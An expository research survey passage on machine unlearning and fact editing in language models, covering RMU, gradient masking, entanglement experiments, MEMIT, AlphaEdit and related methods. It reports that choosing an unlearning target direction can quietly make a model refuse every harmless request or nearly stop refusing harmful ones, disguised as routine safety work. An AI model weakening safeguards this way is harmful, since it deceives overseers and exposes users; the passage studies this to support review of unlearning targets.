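Protecting knowledge close to what was removed can also bring back the removed knowledge. Cheng and colleagues divide the retain set into examples adjacent to the forget set and examples remote from it. In one experiment, they made an image classifier forget, then restored its performance on the adjacent examples while holding the average loss on the forget set steady. The classifier began to recognise forgotten images again, because the loss fell on those that resembled the adjacent examples and rose on the others.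 For example, four images with a loss of 3 each have the same average loss as two with 0.1 and two with 5.9, but in the second case the classifier recognises two of them. Cheng and colleagues reduced the problem by also penalising changes in how the losses were distributed across the forget set.

These methods try to keep every neighbour in the retain set. That may be reasonable for a benchmark in which someone has already sorted the facts, but a developer cannot decide which facts to keep by their closeness to the removed topic. Among the Wikipedia articles that Rinberg and colleagues retrieved for the 2001 anthrax attacks, the nearest was on the weaponisation of anthrax and the third was on the bacterium. A developer would presumably want to remove much of the first and keep most of the third, which doctors need. The article nearest to Agent Orange, the herbicide used in the Vietnam War,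 was about an album of the same name.

Closeness predicts where protection is needed, but it does not tell a developer whether the neighbour deserves it. Suppose a developer wants to remove a weapons protocol, and the retain set contains two texts close to it. One explains how a vaccine works. The other is a troubleshooting guide for the same protocol, which slipped through a keyword filter. The developer changes three parameters by x, y and z, with these effects on how well the model recalls each text:

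- the protocol changes by x
- the vaccine text changes by 0.8x + 0.6y
- the guide changes by 0.8x + 0.6z

Both neighbours have a similarity of 0.8 to the protocol. The developer sets x = −1 to remove the protocol, then chooses y and z to minimise the squared change in each neighbour, multiplied by its weight w, plus a small penalty of 0.36(y² + z²) for moving the parameters. Each neighbour then loses 0.8/(1 + w).

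| Developer's choice | Vaccine text loses | Guide loses |
|---|---|---|
| No protection for neighbours | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Weight 1 for each | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Weight 3 for each, because both are close | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Weight 3 for the vaccine text, 0 for the guide | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Weight 3 for the vaccine text, guide moved to the forget set | 0.20 | 1.00 |

Weighting by closeness saves most of the vaccine text, but it saves the guide just as well. To treat them differently, someone has to read both and decide which to keep. Giving the guide a weight of zero still leaves a fifth of it intact, so the developer has to move it to the forget set to remove it completely.

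The weights can separate these texts only because one depends on y and the other on z, as with any two behaviours. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) therefore varies the model itself.

### The direction of the misdirection

RMU also requires choosing a target for the model's activations on hazardous text. An earlier version of the method pushed activations in a direction meant to resemble a novice's knowledge. Li and colleagues then found that the target vector's length mattered but its direction did not, so they switched to a random direction and got the same performance. Their tests covered only hazardous knowledge, general knowledge and conversation, so the choice of direction may still affect what else the model keeps, even though a random one seems to involve no value judgement.

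Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, tested other behaviours. They trained a simple classifier to distinguish activations on two kinds of prompt, such as harmful and harmless requests. During unlearning, they pushed the activations on WMDP's hazardous texts from their original positions along the direction the classifier had learned, with Wikitext as the retain set. The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B, in percent.

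| Model | Refuses harmless instructions | MMLU | WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.8 | 63.8 | 58.7 |
| Unlearned, random direction | 4.8 | 62.7 | 34.0 |
| Unlearned, refusal direction | 100.0 | 62.5 | 31.8 |

The unlearned models score similarly on the two standard tests, and the one with the refusal direction has the better WMDP score. But that model refused every harmless instruction it was tested on.

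Other directions changed other behaviours. A direction for truthfulness raised Zephyr-7B's accuracy on a multiple-choice test of common misconceptions from 39.0% to 44.9%, while accuracy with a random direction was 38.4%. With a direction for positive sentiment, the same model recognised only 43.9% of negative film reviews as negative, down from 82.5%. Dang and colleagues also tried removing the refusal direction from Llama's activations on hazardous text, and its refusals of harmful requests fell from 98.1% to 1.9%. Its MMLU score also fell, to 55.1%, which might prompt a developer to investigate.

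A likely explanation is that training changes parameters that the model also uses to handle instructions and reviews, while the retain term protects only its activations on encyclopaedia articles. Someone malicious could use this to weaken a model's safeguards while appearing to apply a routine safety measure. Dang and colleagues therefore recommend that developers document and review the target along with the forget and retain sets.

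Random directions mostly had small effects, with some exceptions. In one test, a random direction reduced Mistral-7B's accuracy on positive film reviews from 89.8% to 6.1%, mostly because the model stopped giving either of the two permitted answers. Dang and colleagues prove that when activations have thousands of dimensions, a direction drawn uniformly from all possible directions is very likely to be almost at right angles to any given concept. The proof does not cover RMU's original choice of u, because Li and colleagues describe drawing each entry between 0 and 1, so no entry is negative. Two vectors drawn this way have a cosine similarity of about 0.75, compared with near 0 for two uniformly drawn directions. A concept whose direction has mostly positive entries could therefore overlap substantially with u.

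## The same removal in models with more and less entangled knowledge

The damage from removal depends on the model as well as on the method's retain set, set of weights and target direction. Interpretability researchers have long assumed that removal does less damage when a model stores the knowledge to be removed separately from the knowledge to be kept. *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* tested this by keeping each image classifier fixed and choosing forget sets that overlapped to different degrees with the other training images. But the forget sets contained different images, so some other property of those images could explain why some sets were harder to remove.

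In September 2026, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt published a more direct test, *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*. They removed biology knowledge from six language models using the same forget set, retain set and algorithms. In terms of the cost C(d), they kept the weights w_b fixed and varied the structure that determines the damage D_b.

### Reserving parameters for biology

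To produce the six models, they adapted Selective Gradient Masking, which Shilov, Cloud and colleagues had developed for a different purpose in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025). The method confines knowledge of one domain to a few reserved parameters during training, so that a developer can later delete that knowledge by setting those parameters to zero. It is a variant of gradient routing (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, *Gradient Routing*, 2024), in which the user decides which parts of a network may learn from which data.

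The models have 254 million parameters in 16 layers. Each layer contains 32 attention heads, which move information between tokens, and 4,096 hidden units, which process each token separately. The researchers reserved one head and 64 hidden units per layer for biology. They trained on about 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia, of which biology articles make up 3.7%, and masking followed these rules:

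| Articles | When the model predicts the text | When training updates the model |
|---|---|---|
| All biology articles | All parameters are active | Only the biology parameters change |
| A random 10% of the others | The biology parameters are set to zero | Only the other parameters change |
| The remaining 90% | All parameters are active | All parameters change |

For example, if a biology article would normally raise a reserved parameter by 0.3 and a shared one by 0.5, the method raises the reserved parameter and leaves the shared one unchanged. The rule for the random 10% trains the rest of the model to work without the biology parameters.

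Shilov and colleagues applied these rules throughout training. Wybitul and colleagues trained normally at first and applied the rules only for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the steps. In the 40% model, roughly the first 5,800 steps used normal training and the last 3,900 used masking. Wybitul and colleagues kept the masked steps together because they expected that even a few masked steps scattered through training would separate biology substantially. They also left the reserved parameters in place after training and gave the unlearning algorithms no information about them.

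### Checking that the knowledge had separated

The researchers then had to check that masking had changed the entanglement. They sorted the articles into biology, "adjacent" topics (medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment) and everything else, which served as the retain set. For each pair of groups, they sampled 1,024 test examples, averaged the final-layer activations over each one and scaled the result to length 1. This gave two clouds of points, which they compared with three measures:

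- The variance entanglement score divides the spread within the clouds by the separation between their centres.
- Maximum mean discrepancy measures how different the two clouds are as distributions, so it can detect differences in shape as well as position.
- The sliced Wasserstein distance projects both clouds onto 512 random lines and averages the squared distance that points would have to move to turn one projection into the other.

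The first measure comes from *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*. A higher score means more entanglement, the opposite of the other two measures. Suppose one cloud consists of the points 0 and 2 on a line and the other of 4 and 6. Each has a variance of 1, and each centre lies 2 from the overall centre, so the score is (1 + 1)/4 = 0.5. If the second cloud moves to 2 and 4, each centre lies only 1 from the overall centre and the score rises to 2.

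On all three measures, biology became more separate from the other topics as the share of masked steps grew. Most of the change came between 40% and 60%, so the six models are closer to two groups of three than to an evenly spaced series.

The adjacent topics and the retain set served as a control pair because masking treated them identically and so should not have separated them. They still drifted apart, though three to four times less than biology and the retain set did. The researchers suspect they drifted apart because medical and chemical articles contain unlabelled biology.

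### Removing biology from all six models

The researchers applied three unlearning methods to every model. Weighted gradient ascent (WGA) raises the loss on biology text, concentrating on the tokens the model predicts most confidently, while training normally on the retain set. Weight divergence regularisation (WDR) also trains on the retain set, but pushes the parameters as far as possible from their original values. RMU misdirects the activations on biology text. The researchers tried four to six settings per method, with five random seeds each, and stopped a run once the model's loss on biology rose more than a small margin above that of a model trained without biology articles.

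A method can look harmless because it has removed little. The researchers therefore compared the models at equal forgetting, when each model's loss on biology had risen by 0.4 from its starting point. This rise means the typical probability the model gives to the correct next token has fallen by about a third. The table shows how many times more damage the removal did to the unmasked model than to the models with at least 60% masked steps.

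| Method | Damage to the retain set | Damage to the adjacent topics |
|---|---|---|
| WGA | about 4 times | about 4 times |
| WDR | about 1.3 times, with overlapping errors | higher, with overlapping errors |
| RMU | about 4 times | no clear order |

The evidence is strongest for WGA, where the unmasked model did worst at every level of forgetting and the models fell into the same two groups as they did on the entanglement measures. Under RMU, the 20% model did about as well as the highly masked ones, although it was among the more entangled on all three measures. WDR's objective contains no biology text, so it changes parameters whether or not they store biology. That may be why separating the knowledge helped it less.

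The ratios don't measure the absolute size of the damage. RMU's retain losses were about a hundred times smaller than WDR's. If an entangled model's retain loss were 0.1 under WDR and 0.001 under RMU, a 1.3-fold improvement would reduce WDR's loss by 0.023, while a fourfold improvement would reduce RMU's by only 0.00075. A developer using RMU might reasonably decide that such a small reduction doesn't justify retraining a model.

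### The topics that no method was told to protect

None of the three methods used medicine, chemistry or earth science during unlearning, so these topics had a protection weight of zero and the researchers used them only to measure damage. The damage was greater than on the retain topics, as one would expect from their closeness to biology. Cheng and colleagues saw the same thing when they made an image classifier forget aquarium fish. Several methods reduced the classifier's accuracy, particularly on other kinds of fish.

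Under WGA, the disentangled models lost only about a quarter as much on these topics, even though the weight was still zero. In the earlier example, a vaccine text had a similarity of 0.8 to a weapons protocol and lost 0.8 when it had no protection. If different training had reduced the similarity to 0.2, the text would have lost only 0.2, still with no protection. A change in structure can therefore also help behaviours that a retain set cannot protect because nobody thought to include them.

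It would preserve harmful knowledge just as well, such as the troubleshooting guide in the same example.

Under RMU, the results for the models largely overlapped. The researchers conclude that they couldn't detect an order among such small losses, though one may exist. Some damage to adjacent topics is also unavoidable, because a model that knows no cell biology will predict a medical article less well, however it came to lack that knowledge. Even when Shilov and colleagues left biology articles out of training, performance on the adjacent topics fell slightly.

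### What else the training changed

Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that they could not change entanglement alone. They changed the training procedure, which may have altered other properties of the models.

One such property is how much biology the models knew to begin with. Masking lets biology articles update only a small fraction of the parameters. Shilov and colleagues measured the effect in a model of the same size, with masking at every step and the reserved parameters still in place. An ordinary model could match the masked model's performance on biology with 85% less training compute. The heavily masked models in the new experiment therefore probably knew less biology at the start. A rise of 0.4 in the loss may not mean that they lost the same knowledge as the unmasked model, even though each model's rise is measured from its own starting point.

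The researchers also trained only one model at each level. The five seeds varied the unlearning, so they don't show how much two models with the same share of masking would differ by chance. Still, with the same data, all three methods did more damage in the unmasked model, which is better evidence than the earlier comparisons of different forget sets. A stronger test would compare models that know the same amount of biology but separate it to different degrees.

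### When a label becomes structure

The masked models have their structure because someone chose biology as the category and used a classifier to select the articles that belong to it. Wikipedia's classifier scores each article on 64 topics, and the researchers kept only the highest-scoring topic. An article on influenza that scored 0.45 for medicine and 0.40 for biology would count as medicine, and the rules for medicine would apply to its whole text. The experiment, however, treats entanglement as a fact about the model that influences the side effects of removal.

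A value judgement made before training can therefore determine what a developer measures afterwards. Someone who examined the fully masked model without knowing its history would find biology easy to remove. They might conclude that biology is a natural unit, even though it was easy to remove partly because of an earlier decision about what might need removing.

The boundary doesn't have to follow the subject matter. Cloud and colleagues trained a small network to compress images of handwritten digits and forced it to store 0 to 4 in one half of its code and 5 to 9 in the other. This split, which they call "unnatural", has no basis in the shapes of the digits, and an ordinary network trained only on 5 to 9 could encode the other digits just as well. With routing and a strong penalty on large values in the code, the half reserved for 5 to 9 gave an average error of 0.08 on those digits and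 0.32 on the others. Without that penalty and a milder one on correlations between the halves, the split failed. When they split the classes of a larger image classifier in the same way, its accuracy fell significantly.

In the biology experiment, the researchers used the same labels for masking and unlearning, so they tested removing the same knowledge they had trained the models to separate. A developer who later wanted to remove medical knowledge and keep everything else would probably benefit much less from masking, because it had barely separated medicine from the retain set.

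*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method with the same limit. The method gives a model a removable module for each of four domains, including virology and cybersecurity, so one training run allows sixteen combinations of modules. A provider could give approved users access to virology, but could not give them vaccine design alone unless someone had separated it from the rest of virology before training.

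### Missing and mistaken labels

Gradient routing works surprisingly well even when some labels are missing, which Cloud and colleagues attribute to an effect they call absorption. Training on labelled text first builds useful features in the reserved parameters. Those features then help the model predict similar unlabelled text, which leaves less error for the other parameters to learn from, so the other parameters don't develop the same features.

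Shilov and colleagues measured absorption in models trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the language to remove. In one run, they left 20% of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved parameters, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled text. A filter that missed the same text would have let the model learn from all of it. Roland and colleagues' method also removed knowledge more thoroughly than filtering when half of the labels were missing.

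In these tests, labels were missing at random. Real classifiers tend to miss particular kinds of text, such as hazardous advice in an unusual style, and Roland and colleagues list such errors as an open question. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) provide some encouraging evidence in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*. In small reinforcement-learning tasks, routing the cheating that a monitor detected also prevented kinds of cheating that it always missed.

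Absorption can also take in knowledge that nobody meant to remove. When Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to one dimension of a language model's activations, Oregon, Texas and Florida became associated with that dimension too. In another experiment, they routed 20 words, including "vaccine", "antibodies" and "tumor", to remove knowledge related to biological weapons. After deletion and some retraining, the loss was 0.182 higher than before on hazardous biology texts and 0.032 higher on general web text. They did not separately test what the model still knew about vaccines or cancer.

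Shilov and colleagues tested performance in fields related to biology after deleting the reserved parameters. They expressed each loss as the share of training compute that an ordinary model could do without and still match the model with the deletion. A negative number means that the model with the deletion outperformed the ordinary model.

| Method | Biology | Adjacent topics | General topics |
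|---|---|---|---|
| Masking, then deletion | 99% | 38% | 5% |
| Leaving out biology articles | about 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Leaving out biology and adjacent articles | about 95% | 67% | −15% |

Masking removed the most biology knowledge, but it also reduced knowledge of adjacent topics far more than leaving out biology articles did. Whether the extra removal justifies that loss depends on how dangerous the remaining biology knowledge is and how much the developer values medicine and chemistry.

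Better labels may not help with some knowledge. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, which describes the work on modules, warns that some capabilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly. Cloud and colleagues claim only that routing may offer better trade-offs, because removing one capability may necessarily harm others that depend on the same knowledge.

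## Editing facts while protecting a sample of Wikipedia

Masking during pretraining gives a developer separate parameters to delete, but most models aren't trained this way. To correct one outdated fact in an ordinary model, a developer has to change parameters that the model also uses for arithmetic, code and much else. The leading editing methods measure a layer's inputs on a reference sample, usually Wikipedia articles, and look for an edit that changes the layer's outputs on that sample as little as possible.

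### How MEMIT rewrites a fact

*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEMIT, a method that can edit thousands of facts at once. MEMIT changes a matrix W inside a layer, which maps an input vector k to an output vector Wk. The researchers treat W as a store in which k is a key that represents a subject, such as Michael Jordan, and Wk is the value the model retrieves for it, which includes the sport he plays.

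To make a model answer "baseball" instead of "basketball", MEMIT takes these steps:

1. It records the key that reaches W when the model reads the last token of "Michael Jordan", averaged over several contexts.
2. It searches for an activation that would lead the model to answer "baseball". The gap between that activation and the current one determines R, the change that the output for this key needs.
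3. It computes a change Δ to W that produces roughly the required output. For many facts, K holds one key per column and R one required change per column, and the aim is ΔK ≈ R.
4. It spreads the change over several neighbouring layers, six of them in GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters.

Because a key has thousands of entries, many different Δ can satisfy step 3 for a handful of facts. MEMIT prefers one that hardly changes the outputs for other keys. For any key k, the output changes by Δk. The average of ‖Δk‖² over a reference sample equals tr(ΔCΔ'), where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, the prime marks a transpose, and C is the key covariance, the average of kk' over the sample. MEMIT therefore minimises

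‖ΔK − R‖² + λ tr(ΔCΔ')

The number λ, typically 15,000, balances old knowledge against new.

There is no list of the keys a model stored during training, so Meng and colleagues assume that they resemble a random sample of inputs, which by convention comes from Wikipedia. When they used MEMIT to make 10,000 factual corrections to GPT-J, accuracy on those facts rose from 26.4% to 96.7%, while accuracy on unrelated facts fell only from 27.0% to 26.6%. The test covered only facts, and *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), which introduced MEMIT's predecessor, ROME, acknowledges that its experiments left out logical, spatial and numerical knowledge.

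### Where the change goes

Setting the derivative of MEMIT's objective to zero gives

Δ = RK'(KK' + λC)⁻¹

Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Moir*, rewrite this in a form that makes the role of C easier to see. They use the identity

K'(KK' + λC)⁻¹ = (K'C⁻¹K + λI)⁻¹K'C⁻¹

To check it, multiply both sides on the left by K'C⁻¹K + λI and on the right by KK' + λC. Each side becomes K'C⁻¹KK' + λK'. As λ shrinks towards zero, the update approaches

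Δ = R(K'C⁻¹K)⁻¹K'C⁻¹

In this limit the edit is exact, because ΔK = R. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) draws the same distinction between ROME, which requires an exact edit, and MEMIT, which allows an approximate one. With only one fact to edit, λ changes the size of the update but not its direction, which is always k'C⁻¹. The sample alone therefore determines which parts of the key the update uses.

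For example, suppose a layer has two inputs and one output, and a new fact with key k = (1, 1) requires the output to rise by 1. Any update (a, b) with a + b = 1 achieves this. If C is diagonal with entries 100 and 1, then C⁻¹k is (0.01, 1) and k'C⁻¹k is 1.01. Dividing the first by the second gives an update of about (0.01, 0.99), so 99% of the change falls on the direction that is rare in the sample. If both diagonal entries are 100, the change splits evenly, (0.5, 0.5).

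The mix of texts alone can make C lopsided. Suppose encyclopaedic text produces the key (10, 0) and arithmetic the key (0, 10), so that both use the layer equally strongly. A sample with 99 encyclopaedic keys for every arithmetic one has C = diag(99, 1). The edit then changes the output for encyclopaedic text by 0.1 and the output for arithmetic by 9.9. With equal numbers of each, both outputs change by 5. Only the default weights differ between the two cases, since the model and the new fact are the same.

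### From a penalty to a projection

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, objected that a penalty always trades old knowledge against new, and they wanted edits that leave the old knowledge completely unchanged. Their method splits the space of keys into perpendicular directions, the eigenvectors of C. Each direction has an eigenvalue that measures how strongly the sample uses it. The method discards every direction with an eigenvalue above 0.01 and builds a matrix P that projects onto the rest. It then applies only updates of the form ΔP, and penalises both their size and any disturbance to earlier edits.

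If the sample did not use the remaining directions at all, this would keep the layer's output the same for every key in the sample. Fang and colleagues tested the method with 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B. The edit succeeded for 98.9% of facts, compared with 65.7% under MEMIT. On the benchmark's neighbouring facts, which should stay the same, the model scored 67.9%, compared with 51.6% under MEMIT and 89.5% before any editing.

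In the example with C = diag(100, 1), a threshold between 1 and 100 blocks changes along the encyclopaedic direction and allows them along the arithmetic one. Apart from the small effect of the size penalty, the update becomes (0, 1), so the whole change is along the arithmetic direction. The projection makes the guarantee for common directions stricter by treating every direction below the threshold as unused.

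### Changing the sample

Earlier work concentrated on how to preserve a model's knowledge, whereas Kwon and colleagues ask "what exactly should be preserved?" They suspected that edited models lost mathematics and programming long before general knowledge because Wikipedia was the text chosen for protection. They tested this on OLMo-2-Instruct, whose pretraining data is public, by making 2,000 edits with MEMIT and varying only the texts used to compute C. The table shows the percentage of problems the model solved on HumanEval, a programming test, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

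| Source of C | HumanEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| No editing | 39.0 | 77.3 |
| Wikipedia, the usual copy | 14.0 | 35.2 |
| Wikipedia, the copy in a pretraining corpus | 23.2 | 37.8 |
| The model's whole pretraining mix | 23.8 | 48.5 |
| Text written by the model itself | 26.8 | 48.3 |

The pretraining mix clearly protected mathematics better than either copy of Wikipedia. The evidence on programming is weaker, because switching to another copy of Wikipedia produced nearly all of the gain, and HumanEval has only 164 problems, so that gain amounts to about 15 of them. The mix also slightly lowered the share of successful edits, from 83% to 79%. It only delayed the damage, and after 5,000 edits the model solved at most 5% of the mathematics problems with any of the three main samples.

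Few developers can use a pretraining mix, because most companies keep theirs private. Even if they had access, the mix would reflect the model before its later training as an assistant. Kwon and colleagues therefore propose Moir, which samples text from the model itself. It gives the model one random token, lets it continue for up to 256 more, and repeats this 100,000 times. Starting with the usual beginning-of-text marker worked less well, because over half of the samples then opened with the marker for an assistant's reply, and many continued with phrases such as "Certainly!". A random first token produced more varied text, including database queries, French prose and cycling results.

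Computing C from the model's own text instead of Wikipedia helped most on Qwen3-8B. The model solved 88.2% of the GSM8K problems before editing. After 20,000 edits with AlphaEdit in a single batch, it solved 79.9% when C came from its own text and 10.9% when C came from Wikipedia. On OLMo-2 and Llama-3.1, however, the two samples gave scores within about a point of each other.

Part of the difference on Qwen3 may arise because the model changed less when fewer edits succeeded. At 10,000 edits, 62% had succeeded with Wikipedia but only 47% with the model's own text. A run of 5,000 edits applied one after another is better evidence, because there slightly more edits succeeded with the model's own text (85% compared with 81%), and the GSM8K score was still much higher (56.5% compared with 0.2%).

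In the same run, accuracy on neighbouring facts was 57.3% when the protected sample came from Wikipedia and 36.9% when it was the model's own text. Kwon and colleagues describe using the model's own text as an improvement without a trade-off in editing quality, but the trade-off on this measure was large. A publisher of reference books might well prefer the Wikipedia version, even though it is worse at arithmetic.

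### Why importance on the output side cancels

Kwon and colleagues prove that giving more protection to a layer's influential outputs has no effect on an exact edit. A developer might hope to set priorities this way, rather than through the sample, because some outputs strongly affect what the model goes on to say and others barely matter.

They start from a standard approximation that splits a layer's Fisher matrix into two smaller matrices. A is the average of kk' over the inputs, which is just the key covariance. G is the average of gg', where g is the gradient of the model's loss with respect to the layer's outputs, so G measures how sensitive the model is to each output. The damage from an update is then tr(GΔAΔ'), up to a constant. The proof takes four steps:

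1. Minimise tr(GΔAΔ') subject to ΔK = R.
2. With a matrix Λ of Lagrange multipliers, one for each required output, the condition for a minimum is 2GΔA = ΛK'. Hence Δ = ½G⁻¹ΛK'A⁻¹.
3. Since ΔK must equal R, ½G⁻¹Λ has to equal R(K'A⁻¹K)⁻¹.
4. Substituting this into step 2 gives Δ = R(K'A⁻¹K)⁻¹K'A⁻¹, which does not contain G.

This is the limiting update from before, with A in place of C. G drops out because the edit already fixes how much every output must change for the new key, so the method can't protect an important output by changing an unimportant one instead. The only remaining choice is which input directions to use for the change, and A determines that choice.

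Suppose the small layer had two outputs that both need to rise by 1, and the second were a thousand times as important as the first. With C = diag(100, 1), the update for each output would still be (0.01, 0.99), so the edit would damage arithmetic equally in both outputs.

The result covers exact edits. With a finite λ, adding G to MEMIT's penalty would change the edit, because the method could then make less of the requested change in the sensitive outputs. MEMIT and AlphaEdit leave G out of their formulas. Their other settings, such as λ and AlphaEdit's threshold, control how strongly each method protects the sample as a whole. The only way to give one existing ability priority over another is to change which texts go into the sample, or in what proportions.

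The proof also assumes that a single G applies to all inputs. *FisherEdit* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption by adapting elastic weight consolidation, the penalty with a separate stiffness for each parameter. Each output then has its own weights on the input directions, so nothing cancels. But the researchers estimate the stiffnesses from 1,000 MMLU exam questions, so the method's priorities still depend on a sample.

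### What a model often says

Sampling text from the model is a sensible way to estimate which inputs it now handles. Kwon and colleagues compared the probabilities the model assigns to different kinds of text, and its own samples resembled its assistant training data far more closely than Wikipedia did. They present this as an answer to the question of what to preserve. But the proportions of the sample become the protection weights, and how often a model produces a kind of text doesn't establish how much that text matters.

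Weighting by frequency minimises expected harm if every failure does the same harm and the sample matches how people use the model, but neither condition holds here. A hospital's chatbot may write a thousand greetings for every warning about an overdose, and spoiling a warning does much more harm than spoiling a greeting. Continuations of random tokens also don't match what patients ask, and collecting more of them would only give a more precise estimate of the same proportions.

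Kwon and colleagues concede part of this. They warn that if training has narrowed a model's output to a few patterns, the text it generates may not cover rare or specialised abilities, and they don't claim their sample is the best possible.

Refusing dangerous requests may be one such ability. The researchers print 30 examples of text that began with the usual marker and 30 that began with a random token. They label five of the first group as refusals and none of the second. These are selected examples, so they can't show how common refusals were in either sample. Still, they suggest that the random token, which the researchers adopted because it gave better overall scores, may have reduced the protection for refusals.

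The scores could not have revealed this, because none of the six tests of preserved ability includes a request that the model should refuse. The tests cover general knowledge, school mathematics, programming, science questions and two kinds of common sense. Kwon and colleagues make a deliberate and explicit value judgement in the scoring. They don't regard a model that has lost a core ability as mostly preserved, so they combine the six results with a harmonic mean, which falls to zero if any one of them does. Adding a seventh test for refusals would extend the same principle to safety.

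Their own calculations also show how a developer could choose the weights. To build C for the pretraining mix, they computed a separate matrix for each of five kinds of text and added them together:

C = Σ_i w_i C_i

They set the weights to the proportions in the training data: 95.4% for web pages, 2.1% each for code and science, 0.6% for mathematics and 0.1% for Wikipedia. They point out that trying other weights requires no new sampling. A developer could add a matrix for refusals, or for overdose warnings, and weight it according to its importance.

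Weights would shift the edit's harm between abilities but not eliminate it. In the two-input example, a developer who cared a great deal about arithmetic could raise its entry until C = diag(100, 900). The update would become (0.9, 0.1). The output for arithmetic would change by 1 instead of 9.9, but the output for encyclopaedic text would change by 9. Adding the new fact has to change at least one of these outputs, and the weights determine which changes more. They don't determine which related facts an edit should change.

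### A null space that is not quite empty

Edits can also damage abilities that the sample represents well. AlphaEdit's guarantee requires directions that the sample does not use at all, but *BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) points out that real samples usually use every direction at least slightly. The true null space then contains only the zero vector, so no edit is possible within it. AlphaEdit works in practice because it rounds small eigenvalues down to zero, so every edit slightly disturbs the protected keys.

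Suppose the sample's keys have an average squared size of 0.01 along some direction that falls just below the threshold. Their typical size along it is 0.1, so an edit of size 1 in that direction changes the protected outputs by about 0.1. A thousand such edits that all push the same way would change them by about 100.

Liu and colleagues found that this leakage grew throughout 2,000 successive edits to Llama-3-8B and often exceeded the leakage under MEMIT, which does not guarantee such protection. Lowering the threshold would reduce leakage but make facts harder to edit. When Yang and colleagues lowered it, neighbouring facts were better preserved, but far fewer edits succeeded. *When Successful Knowledge Graph Edits Displace Correct Answers* (2026) shows the extreme case in a simpler kind of model, which stores facts as vectors with 256 entries. For 15 of 16 types of fact with at least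 1,000 protected examples each, there was no direction in which an edit could preserve every protected score exactly.

BetaEdit keeps the projection but restores MEMIT's penalty on the sample, to limit any effect on it that the projection fails to block. It also recomputes the projection every 1,000 edits to protect earlier edits too. Lyu, Gu and colleagues (2025) had already found in *EvoEdit* that AlphaEdit's fixed projection fits less well as edits accumulate, and they update theirs after every round.

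After 10,000 single edits to Llama-3-8B, AlphaEdit's success rate was zero and BetaEdit's was 73.2%. Without the restored penalty, the model had collapsed by 5,000 edits, scoring 10 on MMLU, compared with 59 with the penalty. At 10,000 edits, BetaEdit's model still scored 57.4 on MMLU, but its accuracy on neighbouring facts had fallen from 21.8% to 10.2%.

Yang and colleagues raise a more basic doubt about what the projection contributes. On Llama-3-8B, only a few dozen directions exceeded AlphaEdit's default threshold, so P was almost the identity matrix and left most updates nearly unchanged. Switching off the projection had little effect on the success of edits or on neighbouring facts, while changing the strength of the penalty on the update's size had a large effect on both. This suggests that much of AlphaEdit's protection in that model comes from the penalty, which keeps every change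 small and by default gives all parameters the same weight. This can't hold for every model and setting, because replacing the Wikipedia sample on Qwen3 changed the results greatly. Kwon and colleagues had tuned the threshold separately for each model.

### Repeating AlphaEdit with more edits

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, repeated and extended the original experiments. They confirmed the main results at 2,000 edits, with a success rate of 99.3% on Llama-3-8B and 69.0% on neighbouring facts. AlphaEdit also worked well on Qwen2.5-3B. It failed on Phi-3 and Gemma-2, perhaps because those models arrange or rescale their layers in ways that the method does not allow for.

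General ability remained stable up to about 3,000 edits, the most that Fang and colleagues had tried, and declined after about 5,000. At that point, only 49% of edits to Llama-3-8B counted as successful. An edit counts if the model assigns the new answer a higher probability than the old one, so guessing would achieve about the same rate. By 10,000 edits, the model's MMLU score had dropped from roughly 0.6 to near 0.1. GPT-J's success rate was 48% at 5,000 edits and 98% at 10,000, and Suresh and Hariharan could not tell whether the recovery was real. Liu and colleagues, who applied their edits one at a time, measured 96% for the same model at 5,000, which makes the dip look more like an artefact.

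Suresh and Hariharan also ran XSTest, a safety test that the earlier studies had left out. It mixes requests that a model should refuse with harmless ones that merely sound dangerous. Llama-3-8B's score stayed steady until about 5,000 edits and then fell sharply. Its reading comprehension collapsed over the same range, so the result doesn't suggest that refusals fail earlier than other abilities. The edited models were already producing incoherent text at 2,000 edits, and the researchers could not establish whether the editing or a fault in the published code caused this. A direct test of the sample's role would repeat the edits with and without refusals in C and compare the scores before the model breaks down.

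## What else should change when one fact is edited

A developer using MEMIT or AlphaEdit must supply a new answer for each edited fact and a sample of text on which outputs should stay the same. Neither input covers the facts that follow from the edit. Suppose President Costa leaves office and a developer edits a language model to name the successor, Silva. Some of the model's other answers are now wrong, most are still right, and a few depend on information that the edit doesn't contain.

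| Must change | Must stay the same | Open to dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Who is married to the president | The country's capital | Whether Costa is alive |
| Who commands the armed forces | Costa's date of birth | Who lives in the presidential palace this week |
| Whether Costa is the president | Who won the election that brought Costa to power | Whether the finance minister will keep the job |

The new fact is consistent with Costa having lost an election, resigned or died. Even the first column requires some knowledge of the country, because not every president commands the army.

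### Locality assumes that someone has sorted the facts

Researchers call an edit local if it changes nothing outside its scope. Huang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword*, write the condition as f\*(x) = f(x) for every input x outside the scope, where f is the original model and f\* the edited one. The formula takes the scope as given. Suppose an edit makes Silva the president. If the scope contains only questions about who the president is, a model that correctly names Silva's husband as the president's spouse violates the condition. If the scope also contains questions about the spouse, the same answer doesn't violate it.

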